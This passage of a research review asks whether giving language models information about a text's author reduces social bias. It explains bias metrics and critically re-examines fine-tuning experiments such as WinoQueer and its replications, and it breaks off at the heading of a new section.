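# Does modelling the author of a text reduce social bias in language models?

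## What author information is and how social bias is measured

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to predict, classify or write text. Developers usually train these models without using information about who wrote each text. The models pick up social bias from the text, meaning a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats people of different social groups. Many researchers try to measure and reduce this bias. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023) surveys 273 papers from about a decade of this research, nearly half about gender and over 90 percent about English. One proposal in this research is to let the model use author information, which is anything it receives or infers about the writer, such as a group label (gender, age band, race, region), earlier texts by the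 same person, or dialect.

*The Authors Matter* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of why the writer might matter. Two people write that they can't wait to visit someone's new home. The white American adds "Yes, I going to be a great guest", and the African American adds "Yup, I goin to be a great guest". The messages are otherwise identical, but a neural network trained to recognise sentiment classified the first as positive and the second as negative. It had relied on "yup" and "goin", which are common among African Americans and have no bearing on the writer's mood.

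That classifier is now outdated, but newer models show the same problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 large language models between January and March 2026 on 35 short texts, each written in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English with the same content. The models answered yes-or-no questions about the text or its writer, and no prompt mentioned race or dialect. On average, the share of texts judged professional in tone was 77 percentage points lower for the African American versions. The share judged to have a hireable writer was 31 points lower, and the share judged to have an intelligent writer was 18 points lower. The share judged toxic was 9 points higher. Törnberg made the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features to standard sentences, so they are not natural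 speech. The convention that informal English is less "professional" might explain the result for tone, but it does little to explain the results for intelligence and toxicity.

### Two kinds of social bias

Neither example involves a text that mentions a social group, but much of the research on social bias concerns texts that do. For example, a filter treats a harmless comment as toxic because it contains the word "gay", or a model associates nurses with women. This is bias about people described. Bias against writers is worse or different treatment of a text because of who wrote it, whatever the text is about. Liu and colleagues call the first kind "explicit" and the second "implicit". These terms are a little unfortunate, since psychologists use "implicit" for people's unspoken associations with groups, and the computer version of the psychologists' test measures the kind of bias that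 Liu and colleagues call "explicit".

In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) draw a finer distinction between the gender of the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the speaker. They trained classifiers to predict gender in each role. The one trained on speakers was right 78 percent of the time about speakers but only 47 percent of the time about people spoken about, slightly worse than a coin toss. The classifier trained on people spoken about transferred better, reaching 68 percent accuracy on speakers.

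The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of bias can miss the other or even make it worse. A common remedy is to copy training sentences and swap the identity terms, such as "straight" for "gay", so that the terms no longer predict the label. Liu and colleagues point out that this cannot help where the writer's group shows only in style, because there is no term to swap. An automatic filter that deletes hostile sentences from the training text could well reduce bias about the people described. But *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of moderation research, cites a 2019 finding that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. A filter with that fault would also delete harmless writing by Black authors, and a model trained on the filtered text would learn less of their English.

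Correcting a model's bias against writers may change how it responds to names but not to dialect. In a second experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in short self-introductions. All 19 models rated writers with typically Black names as more hireable than writers with typically white names, by 3 points on average, whereas dialect lowered writers' ratings by 31 points. Törnberg suspects that developers have trained the models against the kind of discrimination that auditors check most often. The experiment did not test this explanation, but the results show that testing names alone can miss bias against dialect.

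### Why ordinary training leaves the author out

A standard language model learns to predict each word of a text from the words before it. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) write in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* that developers traditionally shuffle the documents at random and process each one independently. Two posts by the same blogger are then treated as no more related than posts by two strangers. Soni, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Human Language Models* that the model in effect treats all documents as the work of a single universal author. But people complete a phrase like "I'm going to" differently depending on who they are, where they are and who they are addressing.

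*Human Language Modeling* (Soni, Matero and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "ecological fallacy" for treating several observations from one source as independent, as language models do when they process each of an author's texts separately. A medical researcher would make the same mistake by analysing a hundred blood pressure readings from ten patients as if they came from a hundred patients. The paper's remedy is to predict the next word from the author's earlier texts as well as the current one.

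The term "ecological fallacy" has an older and more familiar meaning, which is drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about their group. An example is assuming that someone is rich because they live in a district with a high average income. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) use the term in this sense in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. They built models to predict how individual annotators, the people who label texts for training, would judge toxic content. Adding components for the annotators' demographic groups did not significantly improve the models. Annotators are not authors, but group labels plausibly have the same weakness when used to model authors, which complicates the case for author information. The fallacy as Soni and colleagues define it is a reason to connect texts by the same person, while the older sense is a reason to distrust group labels. Soni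 and colleagues accept both points, and write in their 2023 paper that people are "more than their group(s)".

The argument shows that ordinary training throws information away, but not that this loss causes social bias or that restoring the information would cure it. In 2026 Soni and colleagues took up a further objection, that a model with billions of parameters has been trained on so many people's language that it no longer needs information about the author. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on texts grouped by author and improved its performance on eight tasks, including predicting star ratings, political stance and age, but none of the eight tests social bias. The standard model also already has some information about the author, because the opening lines of a text reflect the author's dialect, tone and interests, and the model uses these to predict the rest.

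### Where author information can enter

There are five points at which author information can enter a model or affect its training.

1. The choice of training text. A developer can train an existing model further on writing by or about a particular group. Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *WinoQueer*, did this with about 4.3 million tweets on LGBTQ+ topics and, separately, with about 119,000 news articles. The model receives no information about any individual author.
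2. A group label in the input. The developer represents the author's group as numbers and adds them to the numbers that represent the text, or combines the two so that the same word can count differently for different groups. In a variant, the model learns to predict the label alongside its main task.
3. Author history. The developer joins a person's texts in order of time, with a marker between them, so that the model processes each text in the light of the earlier ones.
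4. Removal during training. Here the developer uses group labels in order to make the model disregard them. Balanced training reweights or resamples the data until the correct answer no longer correlates with the author's group. Adversarial removal pits the model against a second one that tries to recover the author's group from its internal representation.
5. The prompt. A user or developer can instruct a finished model to answer as a person with stated characteristics. Users also give information away without meaning to, by writing in a dialect or mentioning a church.

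Removal is on the list, although its aim is the opposite of the other methods', because someone has to obtain the authors' group labels before a model can learn to ignore them. A model that takes labels or author history as input can benefit from them only if they are available for each new writer, whereas after further training or removal the developer can discard them.

### The measures

Five measures of social bias recur in this field. Two, the association test and the paired-sentence score, measure bias about the people a text describes. The other three compare how a classifier treats different groups, and they measure bias against writers when the groups consist of authors.

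The sentence encoder association test (SEAT), from May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, examines a model's internal representations. A model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors serves as a measure of their similarity. The test needs two sets of target sentences, $X$ and $Y$, for example "This is Katie." and "Jamel is here.", with names typical of European Americans and African Americans. It also needs two sets of attribute sentences, $A$ and $B$, such as "This is a friend." and "This is evil." For each target sentence $w$ one computes how much closer it lies to $A$ than to $B$:

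$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

Let $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$ be the averages of these values over the two target sets, and $\sigma$ their standard deviation over all target sentences together. The effect size is the difference between the averages, divided by the standard deviation:

$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma}$$

Suppose two sentences in $X$ have values of 0.3 and 0.1 and two in $Y$ have −0.1 and −0.3. The means are 0.2 and −0.2, the sample standard deviation of all four values is about 0.26, and $d$ is about 1.55. A $d$ of zero would mean no difference between the means. On the names test, May and colleagues obtained 1.07 for InferSent, an older encoder, and 0.05 for BERT, a model from 2018. They caution that the test can detect bias but cannot show its absence.

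The paired-sentence score uses the probabilities a model assigns to words. Felkner and colleagues asked 295 LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them and turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences, such as "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". For each sentence $S$ one adds up the log probabilities of the words $U$ that both versions share:

$$\ell(S)=\sum_{u\in U}\log P(u\mid \text{context})$$

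The context is the rest of the sentence for models that fill in blanks, and the preceding words for models that write from left to right. Leaving out the identity terms themselves keeps the mere rarity of a word like "pansexual" from lowering the sum directly. The score is then

$$100\times\frac{\text{number of pairs with }\ell(S_{\text{stereotype}})>\ell(S_{\text{counterpart}})}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

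If the stereotyped version wins in 62 out of 100 pairs, the score is 62. A score of 50 is neutral, because the model favours neither version overall. A score of 40 is as far from neutral as 60, but the harm it represents is less clear, since the model more often attaches the insult to straight or cisgender people. The score also ignores the margin of each win, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

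In *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019) ask whether a classifier's predictions for a group depart from some ideal distribution and, separately, whether its errors are larger for one group than for another. Their standard example of unequal error is the "Wall Street Journal effect". Programs that label parts of speech were trained on that newspaper's articles, and they work best on the language of middle-aged white men, who wrote most of those articles.

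The gap in true positive rates is a measure of unequal error. The true positive rate is the share of cases truly in a class that the classifier puts there. For class $y$ and groups $g$ and $h$, with $\hat Y$ the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $G$ the group:

$$\text{Gap}_y=P(\hat Y=y\mid Y=y,G=g)-P(\hat Y=y\mid Y=y,G=h)$$

If a classifier recognises 90 percent of male surgeons and 70 percent of female surgeons from their biographies, the gap is 20 points. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, computed such gaps for 28 occupations from nearly 400,000 online biographies. They found that the gaps tended to favour whichever gender already dominated the occupation. This compounds the imbalance. If women are 20 percent of surgeons, the rates just given would leave them with about 16 percent of the surgeons that a recruiter's software correctly finds. Deleting first names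 and gendered pronouns shrank the gaps but did not close them. Where there are many classes, *What's in a Name?* (2019) combines the gaps by squaring them, averaging and taking the square root:

$$\text{Gap}^{\text{RMS}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y\in C}\text{Gap}_y^2}$$

where $C$ is the set of classes. Gaps of 20 and −10 points give 15.8. A plain average would give 5, because the two would partly cancel.

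Demographic parity difference disregards the truth and compares how often each group receives the favourable prediction:

$$\text{DPD}=\left|P(\hat Y=1\mid G=g)-P(\hat Y=1\mid G=h)\right|$$

Liu and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on skewed data, and it labelled 62.84 percent of tweets by white authors as happy, compared with 30.32 percent of tweets by Black authors. This difference of 32.5 points indicates bias only relative to some view of what the rates should be, because a perfectly accurate classifier would also show a difference if one group's tweets really were happier.

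Mean error disparity extends the comparison to several groups. Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models*, take a performance score $m$ for each of $k$ groups and average the differences over all pairs:

$$\text{MED}=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}|m_i-m_j|$$

One of their models estimated people's ages from their social media posts. Within five age bands, from under 18 to over 45, the correlations between estimated and true age were 0.223, 0.230, 0.512, 0.485 and 0.106. The disparity is the average of the ten pairwise differences, which is 2.148 / 10, or 0.215. Correlations tend to be low within a narrow band such as 18 to 21, so some of this disparity probably comes from where the bands begin and end. A model that performs equally badly for every group has a disparity of zero, so a low disparity doesn't mean that a model works well.

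### Two opposing hypotheses

The ethics section of Soni and colleagues' 2024 paper describes both a hope and a fear about author information. The hope is that it may help a model interpret people correctly, since the same word can mean different things from different writers. For example, a model that has learned that a writer ordinarily spells "going" as "goin" will no longer treat that spelling as evidence of a bad mood. Human readers make similar allowances. Dinan and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators were much less likely to flag certain remarks about race as offensive when told that the author's dialect signalled membership of the group. On this view, a model that ignores the author is not neutral, because it interprets everyone's writing by the habits of whoever wrote most of the training text. Author information should then reduce errors most for the writers whose text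 the model now interprets worst.

The opposing hypothesis is that author information makes it easier for the model to stereotype. Suppose that in the training data four out of five messages from one group are happy and four out of five from another are sad. A classifier that can tell the groups apart can be right 80 percent of the time by predicting each group's more common emotion, whatever the message says. Liu and colleagues call this a "shortcut", and training reinforces it. A group label would make the shortcut even easier to learn. If so, author information should widen the differences between groups, and changing only the label should change the prediction for the same text.

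The effect of author information on social bias depends largely on whether the model uses it to interpret the words or as a substitute for interpreting them. It may do both. A gain in average accuracy doesn't distinguish between these uses, because the shortcut also raises accuracy when the test data has the same skew as the training data. Better evidence comes from varying the author's group while keeping the text fixed, or from testing on data where the skew is absent or reversed.

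Withholding author information does not reliably prevent stereotyping, because models often infer that information from the text. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the obvious signs of gender, the gender gaps remained. In Törnberg's dialect experiment, models still showed stereotyping when grammar was their only cue.

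## Further training on text written by particular groups

The simplest way to use author information is to choose whose writing an already trained model learns from in further training, called fine-tuning. The task is the same as in the original training. BERT, for example, learned by guessing words hidden in ordinary sentences, and in fine-tuning it might guess words hidden in women's blog posts. After each batch of guesses, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct words more probable. Over thousands of posts, the model's predictions shift towards the phrasing and associations of the new text.

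Further training a model on text written by members of a group could reduce the model's bias about that group if members write about it with fewer stereotypes than outsiders do. Groups do differ in their word associations. For example, Indian bloggers associate "admit" more with hospitals, while American bloggers associate it more with guilt (Garimella, Amarnath and Mihalcea, 2022, *Demographic-Aware Language Model Fine-tuning as a Bias Mitigation Technique*).

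### Women's writing and men's writing

Garimella and colleagues further trained one copy of BERT on 50,000 blog posts by women and another on 50,000 by men. They did the same with Reddit comments, taking the writers' gender from their own profiles or statements. For each group and source, they drew five random samples, trained a separate model on each and averaged the results.

They then ran the association test (SEAT) for career and family, once with male and female first names and once with terms such as "man" and "woman". A positive effect size means that the model associates men with career over family more strongly than it does women. They averaged the absolute effect sizes, so the figures measure the strength of the association regardless of its direction.

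| Model | Names | Terms | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no further training | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| After women's blogs | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| After men's blogs | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| After women's Reddit comments | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| After men's Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

Further training on women's blogs appears to have reduced BERT's average bias score from 0.29 to 0.26, but the score improved only on names (0.48 to 0.37) and worsened on terms (0.11 to 0.15). When Garimella and colleagues separated the scores by direction, they found that the bias on terms had mostly reversed. Of the 0.15, 0.14 was bias against men, so on average the retrained models associated career slightly more with women than with men. This is an improvement if the aim is only to reduce bias against women, but not if the aim is to remove any association between gender and career.

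The difference between the two groups of authors is much larger, at 0.26 for blogs. Nearly all of it comes from the men's posts, which raised the score by 0.23, while the women's posts lowered it by only 0.03. On Reddit, both groups' comments raised it. The evidence that men's text made BERT more stereotyped is therefore stronger than the evidence that women's text made it less so. The comparison between men and women is fairly well controlled, since the genre and the number of examples were the same for both groups, but the topics may have differed. If the men blogged more about their jobs and the women more about their children, the model could have learned the association from the subject matter, regardless of the writers' attitudes.

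Garimella and colleagues also varied the amount of text. With 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 blog posts by women, the mean scores were 0.28, 0.20 and 0.26. The score on terms improved with each increase, from 0.34 to 0.20 to 0.15, but the score on names went from 0.22 to 0.20 to 0.37, so it was worst with the largest sample. If women's writing steadily corrected the model, more of it should have improved both scores. Still, women's text gave a lower mean than men's in all six comparisons (two sources and three sizes), by between 0.07 and 0.32.

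The paper doesn't report the spread across the five runs, and it says in a footnote that some results might vary slightly if the experiment were repeated. A change of 0.03, on a scale that runs to about 2 in either direction, could easily be noise. Garimella and colleagues note that a dedicated technique for removing bias from sentence representations scores 0.27 on the same tests, about the same as training on women's blogs. But BERT originally scored 0.29, so a model can match that technique with little reduction in bias.

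### Region as a stand-in for race

To measure racial bias, Garimella and colleagues used the association test that compares how closely a model ties European Americans and African Americans to pleasant and unpleasant words. They had no text labelled by the author's race, so they grouped two sets of text by region. One set had about 283,000 web page passages per region, and the other had about 80,000 Reddit comments per region. Without further training, BERT had a mean score of 0.23.

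| Region of the text | After web pages | After Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Asia | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Europe | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| North America | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Oceania | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The model trained on African text had the lowest score of the five when the text came from web pages and the highest when it came from Reddit comments. The North American model went from second highest to lowest. If the authors' region determined the bias, the regions should rank in roughly the same order with both sources. Garimella and colleagues suspect that the Reddit comments by what they call the African American group are particularly stereotypical, but say this needs further investigation.

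But these commenters had said they lived in or came from Africa, and African Americans would mostly fall into the North American group. The African web pages came from Nigeria, Mali and Gabon, and English is not the main language of the last two. A writer in Lagos has no obvious reason to associate African American names with pleasant things more than a writer in Dublin does. The experiment shows that the source of the training text can change a racial bias score considerably, but it does not test whether text written by African Americans reduces bias against them.

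### News and tweets about LGBTQ+ people

WinoQueer reports the largest set of results. Felkner and colleagues took 16 models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), and further trained one version of each on news about LGBTQ+ people and another on tweets that the researchers attributed to the community. Each collection had about 4.1 million sentences, so quantity does not explain any difference in results. The average WinoQueer score, where 50 is neutral, fell from 66.49 to 57.22 after training on news and to 49.52 after training on tweets.

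The paper gives the average changes as −10.28 points for news and −17.98 for tweets, which do not match its own scores. The error is in the row for OPT-350m, a small model from Meta. Its score fell from 57.02 to 44.53 after news and 44.82 after tweets. These are falls of 12.49 and 12.20, but the table lists 28.76 and 28.47. The listed falls would be correct for a starting score of 73.29, which is BLOOM-3b's score. With the row corrected, the average changes are −9.3 for news and −17.0 for tweets.

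A more serious problem is that a falling score is an improvement only until it reaches 50, which is neutral. GPT-2 medium started at 55.83, a mild preference for stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, and ended at 38.73 after training on the tweets. By the paper's measure, this is a reduction of 17.1 points, about the average. But the model's distance from neutral grew from 5.8 points to 11.3. Eight of the 16 models ended below 50 after training on tweets, and four did after training on news. The average of 49.52 is close to neutral because scores above and below 50 cancel out.

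The average distance from neutral avoids this cancellation. With $s_i$ as the score of model $i$, it is

$$D=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}|s_i-50|$$

The following figures are calculated from the published scores of the 16 models.

| | Before | After news | After tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 66.5 | 57.2 | 49.5 |
| Mean distance from 50 | 16.5 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Mean excess above 50 | 16.5 | 8.2 | 3.5 |
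| Models below 50 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Both kinds of text brought the models closer to neutral on average. The advantage of tweets over news is 7.7 points when measured by average score, but only 1.7 when measured by average distance from the neutral score of 50. Much of that 1.7-point difference comes from BLOOM-560m, whose score rose from 65.08 to 73.89 after training on news articles. Without that model, the average distance is 8.2 points for news and 7.5 for tweets. Tweets gave a lower score than news in 14 of the 16 models, but a score closer to 50 in only 10.

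This calculation treats scores on both sides of 50 as equally bad. Felkner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has defined what a score below 50 means. Many of the statements are offensive about anyone, but others carry less weight when they concern straight or cisgender people. The third row of the table counts only the excess above 50, which treats every lower score as harmless. By that measure, tweets keep a clear advantage of 4.7 points. The case for tweets therefore depends on how harmful one considers a model that attaches these insults to straight people.

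Bias also varied by identity, which the overall score does not show. Before any further training, one version of BERT had an overall score of 64, but it preferred the stereotype in 92 percent of pairs about LGBTQ people in general and 27 percent of pairs about pansexual people. Further training reduced bias most for the general stereotypes and much less for those about nonbinary and asexual people. Training on news raised the average score for asexual people. Felkner and colleagues suggest labelling the training text by identity and balancing it, which they had not done.

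Their earlier experiment, *Towards WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2022), gave less consistent results. It used a simpler benchmark, with sentences such as "James held hands with him", and smaller collections of the same two kinds of text. The smaller BERT model's score fell from 73.8 to 57.3 with news and 55.3 with tweets. For the larger one, news worked slightly better, lowering the score from 76.3 to 70.3, compared with 71.8 for tweets. A related model, SpanBERT, showed no bias against gay couples on this test before the further training. News raised the score of its larger version from 48.4 to 56.3, and tweets lowered it to 44.0.

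### Replications on other models and in German

The models in these experiments are small and old by current standards. In *PRIDE*, Menke and Hagendorff (2025) repeated part of the work on three newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They could not use the tweets because Twitter had closed the service researchers used to retrieve them. They recovered 54 percent of the listed news pages, about 3.1 million sentences. Instead of adjusting the whole model, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of additional ones, here about 0.04 percent of the total. They also added colloquial terms such as "enby" and "ace" to the benchmark and scored gender identity and sexual orientation separately.

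| Model | Gender identity, before | After | Sexual orientation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.8 | 58.8 | 70.5 | 43.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.8 | 44.1 | 79.4 | 44.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 74.9 | 21.1 | 65.2 | 33.8 |

All six scores fell, by between 16 and 54 points. Menke and Hagendorff describe the articles as journalism by outsiders, so large reductions are possible without any text by the community. Their experiment can't show whether tweets would have worked better. The overshoot also recurred in a more extreme form. Llama and Mistral ended much closer to 50, but Gemma ended further from 50 than it had started on both halves of the benchmark. In pairs about demisexual people (those who feel sexual attraction only after forming an emotional bond), Gemma's score went from 99.6 to 1.9. Before the training, it scored the stereotype higher than the same insult about straight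 people in almost every pair, and afterwards it did the reverse. A model that had simply stopped associating the insults with either group would not produce this result.

A German replication found smaller and less consistent effects. Morch and Braun (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, trained eight small models on a mixture of queer-focused articles from the newspaper *taz* and 2,208 posts from queer-themed or queer-friendly servers on the social network Mastodon. They tested the models on a German translation of WinoQueer and on 387 new sentence pairs based on a survey of 103 queer German speakers. The average score fell by 1.3 points on the translation and by 9.6 on the new pairs.

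The average score on the translated test changed little, but individual models changed a lot. One fell by 18.5 points and another rose by 17.2. The eight models had started close to the neutral score of 50, and by the published overall scores their average distance from it grew from about 5.0 to 9.5 points. On the survey pairs, the same training reduced the distance from about 12.5 to 9.8. Morch and Braun mixed posts and articles in a single collection, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of author. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) is a Dutch version of the benchmark.

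### Authorship, topic and attitude

Felkner and colleagues attribute the advantage of tweets to direct input from the community. But they selected the tweets by searching for the numbers of anti-trans bills and for hashtags such as #transrightsarehumanrights, #DontSayGay and #lesbianvisibilityday, and did not verify who had written them. The collection could therefore include tweets against the bills by people outside the community, and it would leave out LGBTQ+ people's tweets on unrelated subjects. They also did not check the identities of the journalists, some of whom were presumably LGBTQ+.

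The hashtags select for attitude at least as strongly as for identity. People who use #transrightsarehumanrights mostly support trans rights, whatever their own identity. A news article about the same bill is likely to quote both its supporters and its opponents, and so repeat some of the stereotypes in the benchmark. Tweets are also shorter and less formal than news reports, and the topics differ because the researchers used broader search terms to find enough news articles. Any of these differences could account for the lower scores after training on tweets.

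Another explanation concerns vocabulary and has little to do with stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. Morch and Braun note that words such as "cisgender" and "straight", which WinoQueer uses in its comparison sentences, are presumably more common in queer discussions than elsewhere, where people rarely name the majority. If tweets often complain about "cis people", a model trained on them will assign a higher probability to insults about cis people. Its score will then fall even if it assigns the same probability as before to insults about trans people. This would also explain why so many models overshoot. Reporting how the probability of each sentence changed, as well as which sentence in each pair was more probable, would help to test this explanation.

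An author's identity can affect the model only through the words of the text. Developers therefore need to know an author's group only if it helps them find useful text after accounting for topic, genre and attitude. If it does not, they could select text by its content without knowing anyone's sexual orientation or gender.

### The effect of further training itself

If a model's bias score drops after training on women's blogs or queer tweets, it might also have dropped after training on almost any other text. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, tested this for gender bias. They took general English text from the web, news and Wikipedia, removed strongly stereotyped sentences and added copies with the genders swapped. They then compared the original model, the model after training on the unaltered text, and the model after training on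 the altered text. Many earlier studies had compared only the first and the last.

The original Llama 3.1 8B model scored −4.75 on RedditBias, a test of stereotyped sentences on which zero is neutral. After training on the cleaned text, it scored −1.41 or −1.55, depending on the method of swapping. Training on the unaltered text brought the score closer to zero, at −1.16, so a comparison with the original model alone would make the cleaning look more successful than it was. The pattern was similar on a question-answering test where zero is also neutral. The original model scored 0.112, the two versions trained on cleaned text scored 0.056 and 0.077, and the version trained on unaltered text scored 0.016.

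The content of the text did matter on a narrower test, where the models completed sentences about people in various occupations. For stereotypically male jobs, the original model's tendency to produce male completions measured 0.29. Training on unaltered text left it at 0.30, while training on text with genders swapped by the more careful method reduced it to 0.03. For stereotypically female jobs, the unaltered text did better. Görge and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent reduction on standard tests may come from the training itself, and recommend that researchers always include all three conditions.

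Neutral training may reduce a bias score because it weakens the model's predictions in general, including the stereotyped ones. On a test of everyday reasoning, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 60.0 to 53.6 percent after training on unaltered text. Damage on this scale does not seem to explain the earlier WinoQueer results, however. When Felkner and colleagues tested their 2022 models on identifying which words in a text refer to the same person or thing, accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points.

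None of the experiments on LGBTQ+ stereotypes included a model trained on unrelated text. In the 2023 paper, the models trained on news and on tweets had about the same amount of further training, so each can serve as a partial control for the other. The 7.7-point difference between their average scores must therefore come from something in the text. The 9.3-point fall after training on news has no such control, and some of it might have followed training on any 4 million sentences. Menke and Hagendorff's much larger falls also lack a control. For gender, Garimella and colleagues' comparison between the models trained on men's and women's posts is more reliable than their comparison of either model with the original BERT, which had no further training.

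A developer can also lower a paired-sentence score without changing who wrote the text. *From Showgirls to Performers* (Bartl and Leavy, 2024) replaced gendered words in a small general collection with neutral ones, such as "chairman" with "chairperson", and in one version also changed "he" and "she" to "they". After three passes through this edited text, RoBERTa-large's score on CrowS-Pairs, the benchmark on which WinoQueer is modelled, fell from 60.2 to 49.0. This 11-point drop is larger than the average drop in WinoQueer after further training on news, and it took about half a million words and word fragments. Bartl and Leavy did not train a model on the unedited text, so further training alone may explain part of the drop.

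### Whether the scores are stable and predict behaviour

The experiments assume that a lower SEAT or paired-sentence score means a fairer model. If so, slightly different measures of the same bias should at least give similar scores, but often they don't. In Garimella and colleagues' experiment, further training on the same women's blogs improved the score for names and worsened it for terms, although both tests concern gender and careers.

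In a starker example from the German results, GPT-2 scored 8.4 on the translated benchmark's pairs about LGBTQ people in general and 75.3 on those from the German survey. The first figure would suggest a strong preference for insulting straight people and the second a strong bias against LGBTQ people. Morch and Braun also tried a "soft" score, which accounts for the size of the model's preference instead of counting wins. On the translated benchmark, the ordinary score fell by 1.3 points on average after further training, while the soft score rose by 0.8. These inconsistencies may arise partly because GPT-2 learned mainly from English and handles German poorly. Still, a score that depends so heavily on the choice of sentences and the method of counting is weak evidence about a model's general tendencies.

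Different tests of gender bias also give conflicting results. In Bartl and Leavy's experiment, after three passes through the text with neutral pronouns, the model Phi-1.5 improved on CrowS-Pairs, from 55.7 to 51.9, but got worse on RedditBias, from −1.83 to −2.71.

Two papers from 2026 show that surrounding text can also change the result. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose "he" or "she" for a person of unknown gender, such as a mechanic who has finished repairing a customer's car. When the sentence appeared alone, four models' choices correlated with human ratings of how feminine each role seems. The researchers then added a preceding sentence in which a pronoun referred to the other person, here the customer. That pronoun gives no information about the mechanic's gender, but the correlations weakened,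 and most disappeared. In most models, the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the choice for the mechanic. For 19 to 52 percent of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, Kumar and colleagues could not explain the results as a fixed tendency shifted by the extra sentence.

In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 13 models on the same stereotypes in different scenes. A typical prompt placed the model in a particular country and year and named the kind of person it was speaking with. Setting the scene in 1990 instead of 2030 raised the share of stereotyped answers by up to 9 percentage points, and presenting the statement as gossip raised it in five of the six models tested most fully. When the implied listener was unlike the speaker, DeepSeek v3.2 chose the stereotype 13 points more often, while Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed. The models had to choose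 what "most people would consider typical", so the test partly measures knowledge of stereotypes, as Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge. For example, a model could reasonably answer that people held more stereotyped views in 1990.

Neither paper tested SEAT or WinoQueer, but both benchmarks use short sentences without context. If adding one sentence can erase a stereotype or bring it back, a change of a few points on isolated sentences may not carry over to a real conversation. Basu and Chakraborty's 13 points are about as large as many of the changes researchers credit to further training, although the scales are not strictly comparable.

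Direct evidence on bias when models are in use is scarcer and mostly discouraging. Görge and colleagues cite Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), who found that reducing bias in a model's representations of words had no effect on bias in the finished application, or even increased it. They also cite Tokpo and colleagues (2023), who found that changes to the training text often hide bias instead of removing it, and have little effect once a developer has trained the model for a particular task. These studies used older and smaller models.

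Among the experiments on authors, only the 2022 WinoQueer paper also tested its models on a practical task. Felkner and colleagues measured whether their retrained models linked "she" to the right person as accurately as "he". They had expected training on the queer text to narrow this gap, but in most cases the gap widened slightly. For the smaller BERT model, accuracy for "she" was 97 percent of accuracy for "he" without the extra text and 95 percent after training on the tweets. This result shows that training on text by or about one disadvantaged group does not necessarily reduce a related bias. It does not disprove the improvement on WinoQueer, because the paired sentences there measure a different bias.

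### How an experiment could isolate authorship

An experiment to isolate the effect of authorship would need texts that differ in who wrote them but as little as possible otherwise. Researchers could recruit consenting writers, ask them to describe their own identity, and give everyone the same tasks, such as writing a 200-word post about a family event or a proposed law. They would then match the group's texts with the other writers' texts for length, topic, and attitude towards the group, with attitude judged by raters who don't know the writers' identities. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) uses this kind of control to study another question, by training the same model on the same exercises with and without language learners' errors.

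Each model would need four versions: the original, one trained on unrelated text, one trained on text about the group by outsiders, and one trained on matching text by members. The second version measures the effect of further training itself, and the third adds the effect of topic. The effect of authorship is the difference between the last two, measured as distance from neutral:

$$E=|s_{\text{members}}-50|-|s_{\text{outsiders}}-50|$$

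If the model scores 53 after training on members' text and 58 after training on outsiders' text, $E$ is −5, in favour of the members. To test whether this difference is due to chance, the researchers could pool all the writers, divide them at random into two halves many times, and train a pair of models on each division. If random halves often differ by 5 points too, the result is not evidence that authorship matters. The researchers could also repeat the comparison without matching for attitude. If members' text has an advantage only in the unmatched comparison, that would mean it helps because it is more sympathetic, and a developer could get the same benefit from sympathetic text by anyone.

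The tests should include more than paired sentences. A model that helps to screen job applications could rate the same application with and without a mention of a same-sex partner, and a chatbot could answer the same question in several contexts. The models should also be closer to those people now use, since the replications so far have used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Collecting enough text would be the hardest part. WinoQueer used about 4 million sentences per collection, far more than volunteers could write on request. But Bartl and Leavy changed their models' scores with about half a million words and word fragments, which 2,000 people could produce by writing 250 words each.

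## Giving a model the author's demographic group as an input

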